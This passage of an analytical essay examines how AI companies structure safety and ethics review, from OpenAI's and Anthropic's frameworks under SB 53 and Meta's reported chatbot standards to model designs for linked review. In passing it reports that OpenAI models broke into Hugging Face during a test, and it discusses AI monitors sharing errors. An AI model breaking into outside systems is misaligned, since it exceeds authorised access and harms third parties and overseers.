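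The new manipulation category is much less detailed than the other three. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the framework describes three tiers of ability with examples, and OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation, the framework has no finished tiers, only a short explanation that the approach is "exploratory". OpenAI still prefers to monitor models for manipulation after release rather than test them beforehand, much as it did when it dropped the category.

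A reasonable argument for this approach is that monitoring might reveal someone using a model to run thousands of fake accounts during an election, which a test of the model's persuasiveness can't predict. But monitoring begins only once people can use the model, and some manipulation may happen where OpenAI can't see it, so a regulator may well ask for more.

This case supports the view that legal duties can widen a company's attention. OpenAI had used its own judgment to leave manipulation out of its voluntary policy, and the law put the subject back on a list that OpenAI's lawyers help maintain. The case also supports the attention claim, because a company can name a risk without doing much work on it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a single framework that includes a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, so a company evidently doesn't need two documents to give the subject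 its own threshold.

### Does a separate policy make promises easier to drop?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a promise to pause that did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

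For AI that could automate research, there is a large gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself. It recommends that developers be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders could not use the models to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require controls that a company's own chief executive could not get around. Anthropic's plan for itself includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of critical development work and AI systems that search those logs for threats. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that they would be enough.

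Some promises to delay development remain, but they depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one, it would delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety. The promise would end once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead.

Because Anthropic had already moved its duties under SB 53 into the compliance framework, it could change its voluntary policy without altering the document the law requires it to follow. This illustrates the danger of having two documents, which is that readers may remember the stronger promise after only the weaker one remains enforceable.

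A single document would not have preserved the promise, however, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it explains why. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons together. Holden Karnofsky noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, even though people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

Separating legal compliance from safety policy makes more difference between revisions. If the testing schedule that Anthropic missed by three days in 2024 had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could in principle have faced a penalty, and a careful lawyer might have advised it to remove the deadline from the next version. Under a voluntary policy, staff can set a demanding target, miss it and admit the failure with less legal risk. This is useful if someone then corrects the problem, but a voluntary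 target is also easier to lower.

OpenAI loosened its voluntary safety policy in April 2025, before SB 53 became law and before the company had a separate compliance framework. It had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Competition can weaken a voluntary policy whether or not the company also has a compliance framework.

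GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* warns that other developers may weaken their own commitments in response to Anthropic's change. It also notes that voluntary frameworks provided a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If lawmakers continue to base legal duties on what leading companies already do, weaker voluntary policies could lead to weaker laws a few years later.

Voluntary policies can still make companies do things the law does not require. OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and the views of experts. SB 53 would not have required a public summary of Astra's risks until the model was released.

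OpenAI had other reasons to be open that month, since critics were already asking whether the models behind the Hugging Face attack qualified as Critical. But the Preparedness Framework gave its staff a threshold to apply before release and outsiders a specific question to ask about Astra.

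## What happened to ethics reviewers inside technology companies

Companies' published rules on who can stop a release mostly concern catastrophic risks. For ordinary products, such as a chatbot that flirts with its users, companies rarely explain who decides, so outsiders rely on leaks, lawsuits, resignations and interviews with staff. Some reviewers in these accounts approved products alongside the company's lawyers, while others worked in separate teams or advised from outside. OpenAI has defended having no single person or team in charge of ethics.

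### Meta's joint approval

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behavior when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters report, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to compliment a child's looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or a false story about a living person if it added that the story was untrue.

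According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved these standards, as had its chief ethicist. As far as outsiders can tell, lawyers and an ethicist approved a single set of rules in a merged review.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. But he said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters flagged, and the company had no comment on the one about race.

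Bigger changes followed over the next year. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported new rules for teenagers' use of the chatbots. In January 2026 Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI companions until it built a new version, and in July it added alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*. By then Meta was facing critics in Congress and a lawsuit from New Mexico, so these changes are weak evidence about its internal review.

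The case fits the authority claim that a lawyer's approval ends the discussion. An ethicist took part in the review, yet Meta adopted rules that it later disowned. Those rules allowed romantic conversations with children, which are easy to recognize as wrong. If joint approval gives ethical objections any weight, they should have prevailed here.

However, the case doesn't prove the claim. Reuters did not report what the ethicist advised, whether the lawyers approved the standards first, or whether the ethicist could have refused. The passages may also have been mistakes, as Meta says. In a document that long, each reviewer could have assumed that someone else had checked the section on children. Joint approval makes these explanations hard to tell apart, because outsiders see one list of approvals and no record of who objected to what.

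### What Meta's safety staff had said

Internal messages in the New Mexico case suggest another explanation. The state's attorney general obtained them for a lawsuit over sexual material that children encountered on Facebook and Instagram, and a court filing made them public in January 2026. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another reprint of a Reuters report, describes safety staff's objections around the time Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024.

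Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that creating romantic characters under 18 for adult users was not "advisable or defensible", and the company's global head of safety agreed. In March 2024 another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. According to this employee, the AI group's leaders refused and said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had made the decision.

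Meta says the attorney general selected documents to give a false picture. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing, and some partly support him. According to one, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with characters under 18. According to a summary of a meeting that February, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed".

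If the messages are accurate, several senior people had identified the harm and argued about it, and the chief executive's decision ended the argument. A lawyer's approval may have had little effect on the outcome. A separate ethics office that reported to the same chief executive could also have been overruled. But the messages concern the design of the chatbots and don't show how the passages about children got into the written standards.

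### Separate advisers at Google, Axon and Microsoft

Google's best-known attempt to get outside ethical advice ended before the advisers had reviewed anything. In March 2019 the company announced an eight-member council to discuss subjects such as face recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her over her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

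The council never met, so it provides little evidence about whether separate review works. It does illustrate that people who disagree about ethics will often disagree about who should judge it. Legal departments mostly avoid this problem because lawyers have a recognized qualification for answering legal questions. A company could appoint only ethics reviewers whom nobody objects to, but they might be reluctant to raise objections themselves.

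At Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, a board of outside experts on AI ethics reviewed products. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Within days Axon paused the project and nine board members resigned.

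The members could not stop the announcement, but they could embarrass the company by resigning. That may be the strongest power an adviser has, and each adviser can use it only once. Resignations also do less damage when replacements are easy to find. Brookings' *Researchers united* makes this point about AI labs, where some employees have resigned over their lack of influence and others, often with similar ideas, will replace them.

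Microsoft's ethics and society team worked more closely with products. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020, that a reorganization cut it to about seven in October 2022, and that Microsoft then eliminated it during wider layoffs. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its internal rules for AI, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in product teams.

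A former member of Microsoft's ethics team told Platformer that product staff often couldn't see how the Office of Responsible AI's principles applied to their work. The ethics team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. Microsoft kept the people who wrote company-wide rules and laid off a team that looked for problems the rules had missed. This is roughly what someone who believes the coverage claim would fear. The comparison isn't perfect, because the office also reviewed sensitive projects case by case.

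Microsoft and the team disagreed about how much influence the team had. In one memo, the team warned that an image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles, and it suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees said Microsoft had released the tool in test countries without blocking those prompts. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before release in response to the memo. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made changes other than the one the team suggested.

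### OpenAI's case for embedding ethics

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July 2026, less than a year after she joined. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI did not plan to replace her directly. She had worked on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. Ramesh gives no reason for her departure and mentions no launch that she tried to stop, so we shouldn't assume that the company had overruled her.

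Bakalar was Meta's chief ethicist until August 2025. In its report on Meta's chatbot standards, Reuters did not name the ethicist who approved them, and Bakalar's former title is not evidence of what she thought of them.

OpenAI replied that no single person or team there is responsible for AI ethics, and that several research teams consider it as they build models. This is a serious position, though it could also be a convenient way to explain a vacancy. A single ethicist can't follow every design decision at a large company. If she sees a product only when it is nearly finished, the team may have already made the most important choices. Having an ethicist can also let everyone else treat ethics as her job.

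Some of the best evidence for embedding ethics comes from research on dedicated ethics staff. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Interviewees described good experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still change its direction. When they arrived just before launch, the team had to scramble to fix problems, if it could fix them at all. Some product teams didn't see ethics work as their job and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff.

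OpenAI also reorganized its safety work that July. *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company moved safety and research teams closer together to give safety work a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. If that happens, the people who raise concerns could have more influence than a lone ethicist did.

This arrangement can be hard to distinguish from having nobody responsible. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that each team set its own standards and reviewed its own launches, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers then contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Of the six who replied,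 only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

Those numbers are tiny, and none of this is evidence about OpenAI's teams. But it suggests what the company would need to show. OpenAI could name someone in each product team who has time for ethical review, explain where that person can take an objection, and report how often objections changed a product. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a team considered the ethics of a launch and approved it, or didn't discuss the ethics at all.

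### What ethics staff can and cannot do

Most of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed found their coworkers friendly but lacked authority. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team for holding up someone else's launch. Companies promoted people for launching products and meeting targets. Frequent reorganizations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

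Another interviewee left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that he would have to blow the whistle if a serious problem appeared near a launch, and he saw nothing in place to protect him.

Many interviewees had to change how they described their concerns to get anything done. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than reducing it. He never saw such proof. A reviewer who wanted to remove the companion mode's pleas for reassurance might face the same demand, which could be hard to meet because dependent users may be profitable.

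*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in industry, found that these workers made progress by appealing to regulation and product quality. These appeals gave them influence but made it harder to press concerns that fitted neither argument. Legal pressure can therefore give ethics staff more influence while narrowing their work, which supports both the rival claim and the coverage claim.

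Staff also disagree about where ethics belongs. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on wider fieldwork and interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or large offices in California. Almost all the interviewees had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs. They weren't sure whether ethics should sit near legal, policy, research, product design or something else, or whether the person in charge of it should report to a technical executive, the chief executive or the chief lawyer.

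One of them defined ethics as whatever lies outside regulation, and said that the lack of regulation made ethics work easier to organize. Another, a management consultant, said that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves from engineering managers, who take it on because they think it is right, to boards, senior executives and general counsels, who worry about the company's exposure to risk. This resembles what happened to research ethics boards, though it is one consultant's impression and not a history of particular companies.

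The engineers who build the systems report similar limits. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns the engineers had identified themselves. These ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve them. This is a problem for the embedded approach because a team can notice a harm that no checklist mentions and still be unable to address it.

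### Checklists and compliance jobs

If the attention claim is right, staff will spend their time on whatever someone will check. Vlasceanu and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, found something close to this when they studied AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They used grounded theory, building their explanation from the interviews instead of testing an existing one. All the participants were aware of ethical problems but lacked the power to act on them. One said the concerns were all valid and "none of them get raised".

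The study identifies five causes, one of which it calls *compliance displacement*. Engineers hand ethical questions over to tools and checkboxes, and the completed form then stands in for a decision. The other causes are:

- the distance between many engineers and the people who use their work
- leaders who reward speed over care
- commercial pressure that wears down people's motives over time
- a lack of training in ethical judgment.

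The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) does not report how many interviews were conducted, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings. The study describes how displacement works but not how common it is. It also can't show that law causes the displacement, since a company may adopt a checklist because its engineers like them. When an ethics colleague recommended a fairness test, some engineers in Ali and colleagues' study asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and often no such standard existed.

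Metcalf and colleagues worried that a checklist could make people wrongly believe they had finished with ethics. The staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had mixed feelings about checklists, because a checklist could also alert an expert, who would then talk with the team at greater length. At a few companies, every product began with a mandatory impact assessment, which was used to decide who would discuss the ethical question rather than to answer it. A committee had to approve any product that counted as a sensitive use. Interviewees who described this process usually liked it.

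Hiring data also bear on the attention claim. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* tracked jobs in what she calls the responsible technology workforce. Ethics-focused roles, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles in compliance and regulation grew to dominate the field.

The attention claim predicts this decline, but a falling share doesn't have to mean fewer ethicists. The number of ethics jobs would have stayed the same if the whole field had grown about sevenfold. Donig thinks the ethics field largely disappeared. Even if she is right, new laws may not have caused the decline, because technology companies also made large layoffs in these years and many cut their diversity programs.

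### Products that reviewers stopped

News coverage probably makes ethics reviewers look less effective than they are. Reporters can easily cover a resignation, but they are less likely to hear about a product that was stopped before launch, because it has no users to complain. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that inside the industry, too, "companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch." Even a reviewer who changes a design in its first week may not think of the change as a veto.

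Interviews have their own bias, and its direction is hard to know. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, but those with the worst experiences may also have been the most afraid to talk.

In some documented cases, reviewers stopped or restricted something that was probably legal. Axon's ethics board advised against face recognition on body cameras in 2019, and the company agreed not to sell it. The other cases come from interviews that the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM gave Reuters in 2021.

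| Product or project | Who reviewed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition on Axon's body cameras | Outside ethics board | Axon agreed not to sell it |
| AI to help a financial firm choose borrowers | Google's internal reviewers | Google's cloud business turned the client down |
| New AI features that analyze emotions | Google's internal reviewers | Google blocked them |
| Software that imitates voices | Microsoft's internal reviewers | Microsoft restricted its use |
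| An advanced face recognition system for a client | IBM's internal reviewers | IBM rejected the request |

The companies chose which stories to tell Reuters, so the table can't show how often reviewers succeed. Legal risk may also have helped in some cases. Lending discrimination is illegal, so a lawyer might have disliked the lending project as much as an ethicist did. OpenAI's shelved adult mode could be added to the table, though the company's advisers were not the only opponents.

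Even so, these cases show that ethical review inside companies sometimes works. According to Reuters, panels of executives or other leaders made the decisions at Google, Microsoft and IBM, so the reviewers there had some of the authority that Ali and colleagues' interviewees lacked. Axon's board had no such authority and succeeded in 2019 because the company accepted its advice. No reviewer in the five cases is known to have blocked a launch that the chief executive was determined to make.

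A successful objection may also not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that used face recognition to look for people on a watch list. Axon described the test as early research, not a product launch. Nine members of its ethics board had resigned over the drones more than three years earlier.

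## Separate, merged and linked reviews compared on one launch decision

The reviewers at Meta, Google and Axon worked on different products, so it is hard to tell how much the way each company organized its reviews mattered. Keeping the product the same and changing only how the reviews are organized makes this easier to judge.

Suppose the adults-only companion mode is almost ready. The lawyer considers it legal as long as the disclosure, the crisis protocol and the age check work. The ethics reviewer has read the British trial and worries that some users will become dependent. She wants the company to remove the chatbot's pleas for reassurance and test the rest for two months before release. The head of product wants to launch in four weeks.

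### Four ways to organize the review

In a *merged office*, the lawyer and the ethics reviewer both work for the general counsel and give the company one answer. They argue about the pleas for reassurance, their boss decides that a warning to users will do, and the product team receives an approval with four conditions. The record contains the conditions and evidence that the team met them, but probably no mention that anybody wanted a longer trial. The chief executive can overrule the office only by taking a legal risk, so its conditions are hard to ignore. The weakness is that one manager in the office can settle the ethical question before anyone responsible for the whole company has heard it.

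The company could instead ask for *legal clearance followed by ethics advice*. The lawyer clears the feature, and the ethics reviewer then has a week to comment. Both documents go in the file, but nobody has to reply to the ethics reviewer's advice, and the head of product can overrule it by ignoring it. By then the team has legal approval and a launch date, so her request for a trial looks like an attempt to reopen a decision. OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing were in a similar position when they opposed adult mode.

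Going second can also affect what a reviewer notices. Many hospitals ask a second nurse to check a medication dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* cites observations in which nurses did the second check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behavior had influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. An ethics reviewer who starts from the lawyer's four conditions may likewise spend her week deciding whether the warning is clear enough.

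With *two independent opinions*, the lawyer and the ethics reviewer receive the same file on the same day, and neither sees the other's conclusion until both have finished. One executive, whom only the board can overrule, reads both opinions and must answer each in writing. He can reject the ethics opinion, but he must sign his reason, for example that the comfort to lonely users outweighs the expected dependence. A year later, someone can compare that reason with what happened.

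This arrangement stops working when the opinions or the answers become a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, and the second check had become "performative at best". The nurses were short of time and knew the medicines well. One asked why they should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. An executive with forty launches a year will probably start rejecting ethics opinions with a standard paragraph, so a company might reserve the procedure for products unlike anything it has released before. The written answers also carry a legal risk, because privilege may not protect them in a lawsuit.

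Finally, the company could give the ethics reviewer the *power to delay* a launch. She could hold the companion mode for 60 days while the company ran her trial or took the dispute to a committee of the board. She would record why she had delayed the launch and what would persuade her to lift the hold. The board committee could overrule her, but the head of product could not.

A delay suits this disagreement because both sides are partly guessing about dependence, and a trial would give them evidence. It would help less with a dispute about whether adults should be free to choose a risky attachment, which another 60 days wouldn't settle. The reviewer may also be afraid to order a delay, because every hold costs money and makes her enemies, and whoever controls her job can replace her with someone more lenient. If she orders delays often, teams may start describing new features as minor updates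 to avoid review.

A company would therefore need to decide which objections justify a delay. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three similar options for a developer that fails to follow its own safety framework: delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even the paper's most comprehensive approach delays actions only for non-compliance in key areas. A company could place a similar limit on an ethics reviewer's power, but that limit would be harder to apply. A safety framework states in advance what counts as a failure, whereas deciding that dependence is serious enough to stop a launch is itself an ethical judgment.

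Two independent opinions and the power to delay are both forms of *linked review*. In each, different people answer the legal and ethical questions, but the company can't launch until it has dealt with both answers.

### How many problems would each arrangement miss?

A simple calculation can illustrate what a company gains and loses by adding a separate review. The numbers are invented and do not measure this trade-off at any real company.

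Suppose a company's products would cause 100 serious problems if nobody reviewed them, and the law covers 60 of these. A merged office catches 90% of the covered problems and 20% of the other 40. It catches 54 + 8 = 62 problems and misses 38.

The company then adds an independent second review that catches 30% of covered problems and 50% of uncovered ones. Of the problems the merged office missed, the second review misses about 4 of the 6 covered ones and 16 of the 32 uncovered ones, so the two reviews together miss about 20.

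But the company may not act on everything the second review finds. If managers ignore half of its findings, about 29 problems get through.

Suppose the company keeps one office, and its legal authority makes people take its ethical concerns seriously. Product teams consult it earlier and give it better information, so it catches 60% of uncovered problems instead of 20%, and misses only 22 problems.

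| Arrangement | Covered problems missed | Uncovered problems missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged office | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Second review, company acts on every finding | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Second review, company acts on half | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Merged office whose authority improves its ethical review | 6 | 16 | 22 |

Merging the reviews can draw a company's attention away from harms outside the law, while separating them can weaken its ethics reviewers' authority. With these numbers, the company misses fewer problems with a second review than with the more authoritative merged office only if managers act on about 90% of what the second review finds. That comparison assumes the merged office's authority triples its success rate on problems the law doesn't cover. If its authority only doubled the rate, to 40%, the merged office would miss 30 problems, compared with 29 for a second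 review that managers ignored half the time.

The balance also depends on how many of the problems the law covers. If it covered 80 of the 100, the second review would prevent about 10 misses instead of 18.

The calculation makes the second review look better than it should, because the company pays for additional reviewers to do it. A fair test would give the merged office the same extra money. The calculation also treats all problems as equally bad and ignores false alarms. A review that catches half of the uncovered problems by objecting to half of all products would be very expensive.

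### When both reviewers make the same mistake

The total of 20 assumes that the two reviews miss problems independently, but a problem that is hard for one reviewer to notice is often hard for the other. Suppose the second review catches as many problems as before, but overlaps as much as possible with what the merged office had already caught. It then adds only 12 new findings. Even if managers act on all 12, the company misses 26 problems, more than the 22 missed by the merged office with more authority.

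A software experiment shows that people who work separately can easily make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that read radar data and determined whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, then ran the resulting 27 programs on a million test cases.

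Most of the programs were very good, and 23 of them were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to more than one program failing in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed together. Four students had wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would always give the same result as comparing the angles. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult.

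A launch review is a different task, and this was one small program written by students. But the lawyer and the ethics reviewer also work from the same description of the product. If the product team forgets to mention that the chatbot messages users who haven't written for a day, neither reviewer will consider how this affects a lonely user, even if they work in separate offices.

If both reviewers use AI tools to read logs or summarize research, the tools can add another shared source of error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Using different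 companies' models would therefore give the lawyer and the ethics reviewer only limited protection against shared errors.

Agreement between such tools can also be falsely reassuring. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a model may agree with the one it checks because both make the same error. In its tests, pairs of models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of false claims. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers lowered this to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate. The errors in the readings were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

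Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers don't count on chance to make their backup systems different. They look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent this. A company could likewise give its reviewers different sources. The lawyer could start from the product description and the statutes, while the ethics reviewer could read test conversations and interview some of the users. The two could exchange findings after each had written a first opinion.

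### The case for merging

The best argument for a single office is that the lawyer and the ethics reviewer need the same facts. To judge the companion mode, both need to know what it says to a distressed user and how often the age check fails. Two offices would have to ask the product team twice, and one might get an older version of the answer. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review may take longer when information is scattered across several teams. The extra work matters most to a small developer, which may not be able to afford two offices.

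A merged office can also attach an ethical condition to the legal approval that the product team needs. If the ethics reviewer persuades her colleagues that the pleas for reassurance should be removed, the team has to remove them or launch without that approval. Her evidence can also improve the legal advice, because a lawyer who knows how many users may become dependent can better judge what a state could allege under its consumer protection law.

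Having one office also avoids the risk that each of two offices will rely on the other to catch a problem. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) describes the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main civil engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the walkway that he wasn't managing. He assumed that the engineer in charge of that part would catch any mistake, but nobody did.

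Separate reviews could miss a flaw in the companion mode's crisis protocol in a similar way. The lawyer might confirm that the company has a protocol, and the ethics reviewer might assume that the lawyer has seen it tested, so neither discovers that it stops working once a conversation gets long. A single office with one list of open questions would be more likely to notice.

These are good reasons to share facts and keep a common list, but a company can do both and still ask for two conclusions. Even a small developer with one reviewer could require her to answer the legal and ethical questions separately. The argument about legal force is harder to rebut, because an ethics reviewer outside the legal office can't withhold a legal approval. To give the ethics reviewer comparable influence, the company would have to let her delay the launch or require an executive to respond to her.

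### The three lines of defense

Banks and many other companies divide risk management in another way. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI developers could adopt their model.

The first line is the managers who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line gives them expert help and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that examines everyone else's work and reports to the board.

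For the companion mode, the head of product is in the first line. The lawyer and the ethics reviewer could both be in the second line, because Schuett lists legal and ethical knowledge among the expertise that product teams may need. The model separates people who take risks from people who check those risks, so a company could follow it with one office for law and ethics or with two.

Schuett is also cautious about giving this role to existing ethics and safety teams. He writes that they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk and that companies should arguably keep them out of the second line. But he notes that the risk teams at big technology companies mostly worry about business risks, such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. A developer that expanded such a team, as he suggests, would need to make sure it also asked about harm to users.

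Internal audit could add a check, missing from all four arrangements, on whether the executive answered the ethics opinion, whether his reason addressed it, and whether the team kept its promises after launch. According to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, audits of this kind, which cover decision rights and the power to override safeguards, cost less and disrupt releases less than audits of the models themselves. An annual audit might still come too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so each audit would cover roughly three releases, most of them already in use.

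An auditor may also check only whether procedures were followed, as the annual outside review of Anthropic's voluntary policy does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft's framework half marks for internal audit because it was unclear whether the auditors would test how well its risk controls worked or only whether staff had followed the framework.

The model has been popular since the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey, three-quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organization followed it. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, though some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units.

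Critics say the model gives a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The second line may also see only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett accepts these criticisms but thinks a company can reduce the problems by implementing the model well. He expects it to reveal at least some risks that nobody is managing. That seems likely, especially at a company that has never written down who is responsible for each risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends the simpler step of putting development and testing under different managers.

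### Licensing AI engineers

Under all these arrangements, the reviewers depend on the company for their authority. Sharma would give some of that authority to a profession instead. She proposes requiring a federal license for anyone who builds commercial AI products, much as states require licenses for doctors and lawyers. A board of engineers and members of the public would set technical and ethical standards, and engineers who broke them could lose their licenses.

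After the walkway collapse, the civil engineers' professional body held the engineer who sealed the final design responsible for all of it, including the parts other people had managed. Sharma wants a similar rule for whoever gives final approval to an AI product. For the companion mode, one named engineer would have to answer for the age check, the crisis protocol and the pleas for reassurance.

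The same engineer would also have a reason to refuse. A hospital can't order a doctor to see so many patients that she commits malpractice, and Sharma argues that an AI developer similarly couldn't order an engineer to break her profession's standards. Lawfare has also published the argument that such standards would protect engineers under pressure to build faster. An engineer who lost her job for refusing would keep her license and could use it at another company. Ethics staff who leave technology companies today have no equivalent protection.

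A license would help less if the profession disagreed. In a malpractice case, a court would compare the engineer's conduct with what other experts consider acceptable, and following a minority view would be a defense if responsible experts supported it. Research on AI companions has produced mixed findings, so an engineer who approved the pleas for reassurance and one who refused to build them might both meet the standard. The license would protect each engineer's judgment, but it would not help the company decide which of them was right.

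Sharma wants the standards to be detailed and prescriptive, which would settle more of these cases but could turn the standards into one more checklist. Sharma would also exempt research from licensing. Depending on how the board defined research, the exemption might cover internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Professions can also use licensing to keep out competitors, and US medical boards often lack the money and staff to discipline bad doctors. Sharma's remedies include better funding, public members on the board and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. These could help but would also make the profession less independent of government.

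Few software engineers wanted a license when one was available. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license them, according to NSPE (2018), a society of professional engineers. A national exam followed in 2013. NCEES, which ran it, counted 81 candidates in five sittings, and its exam committee recommended ending the exam. Most software jobs didn't require a license, so engineers had little reason to take it. A federal requirement would change that, but Sharma accepts that creating the profession could take years, and the head of product wants to launch the companion mode in four weeks.
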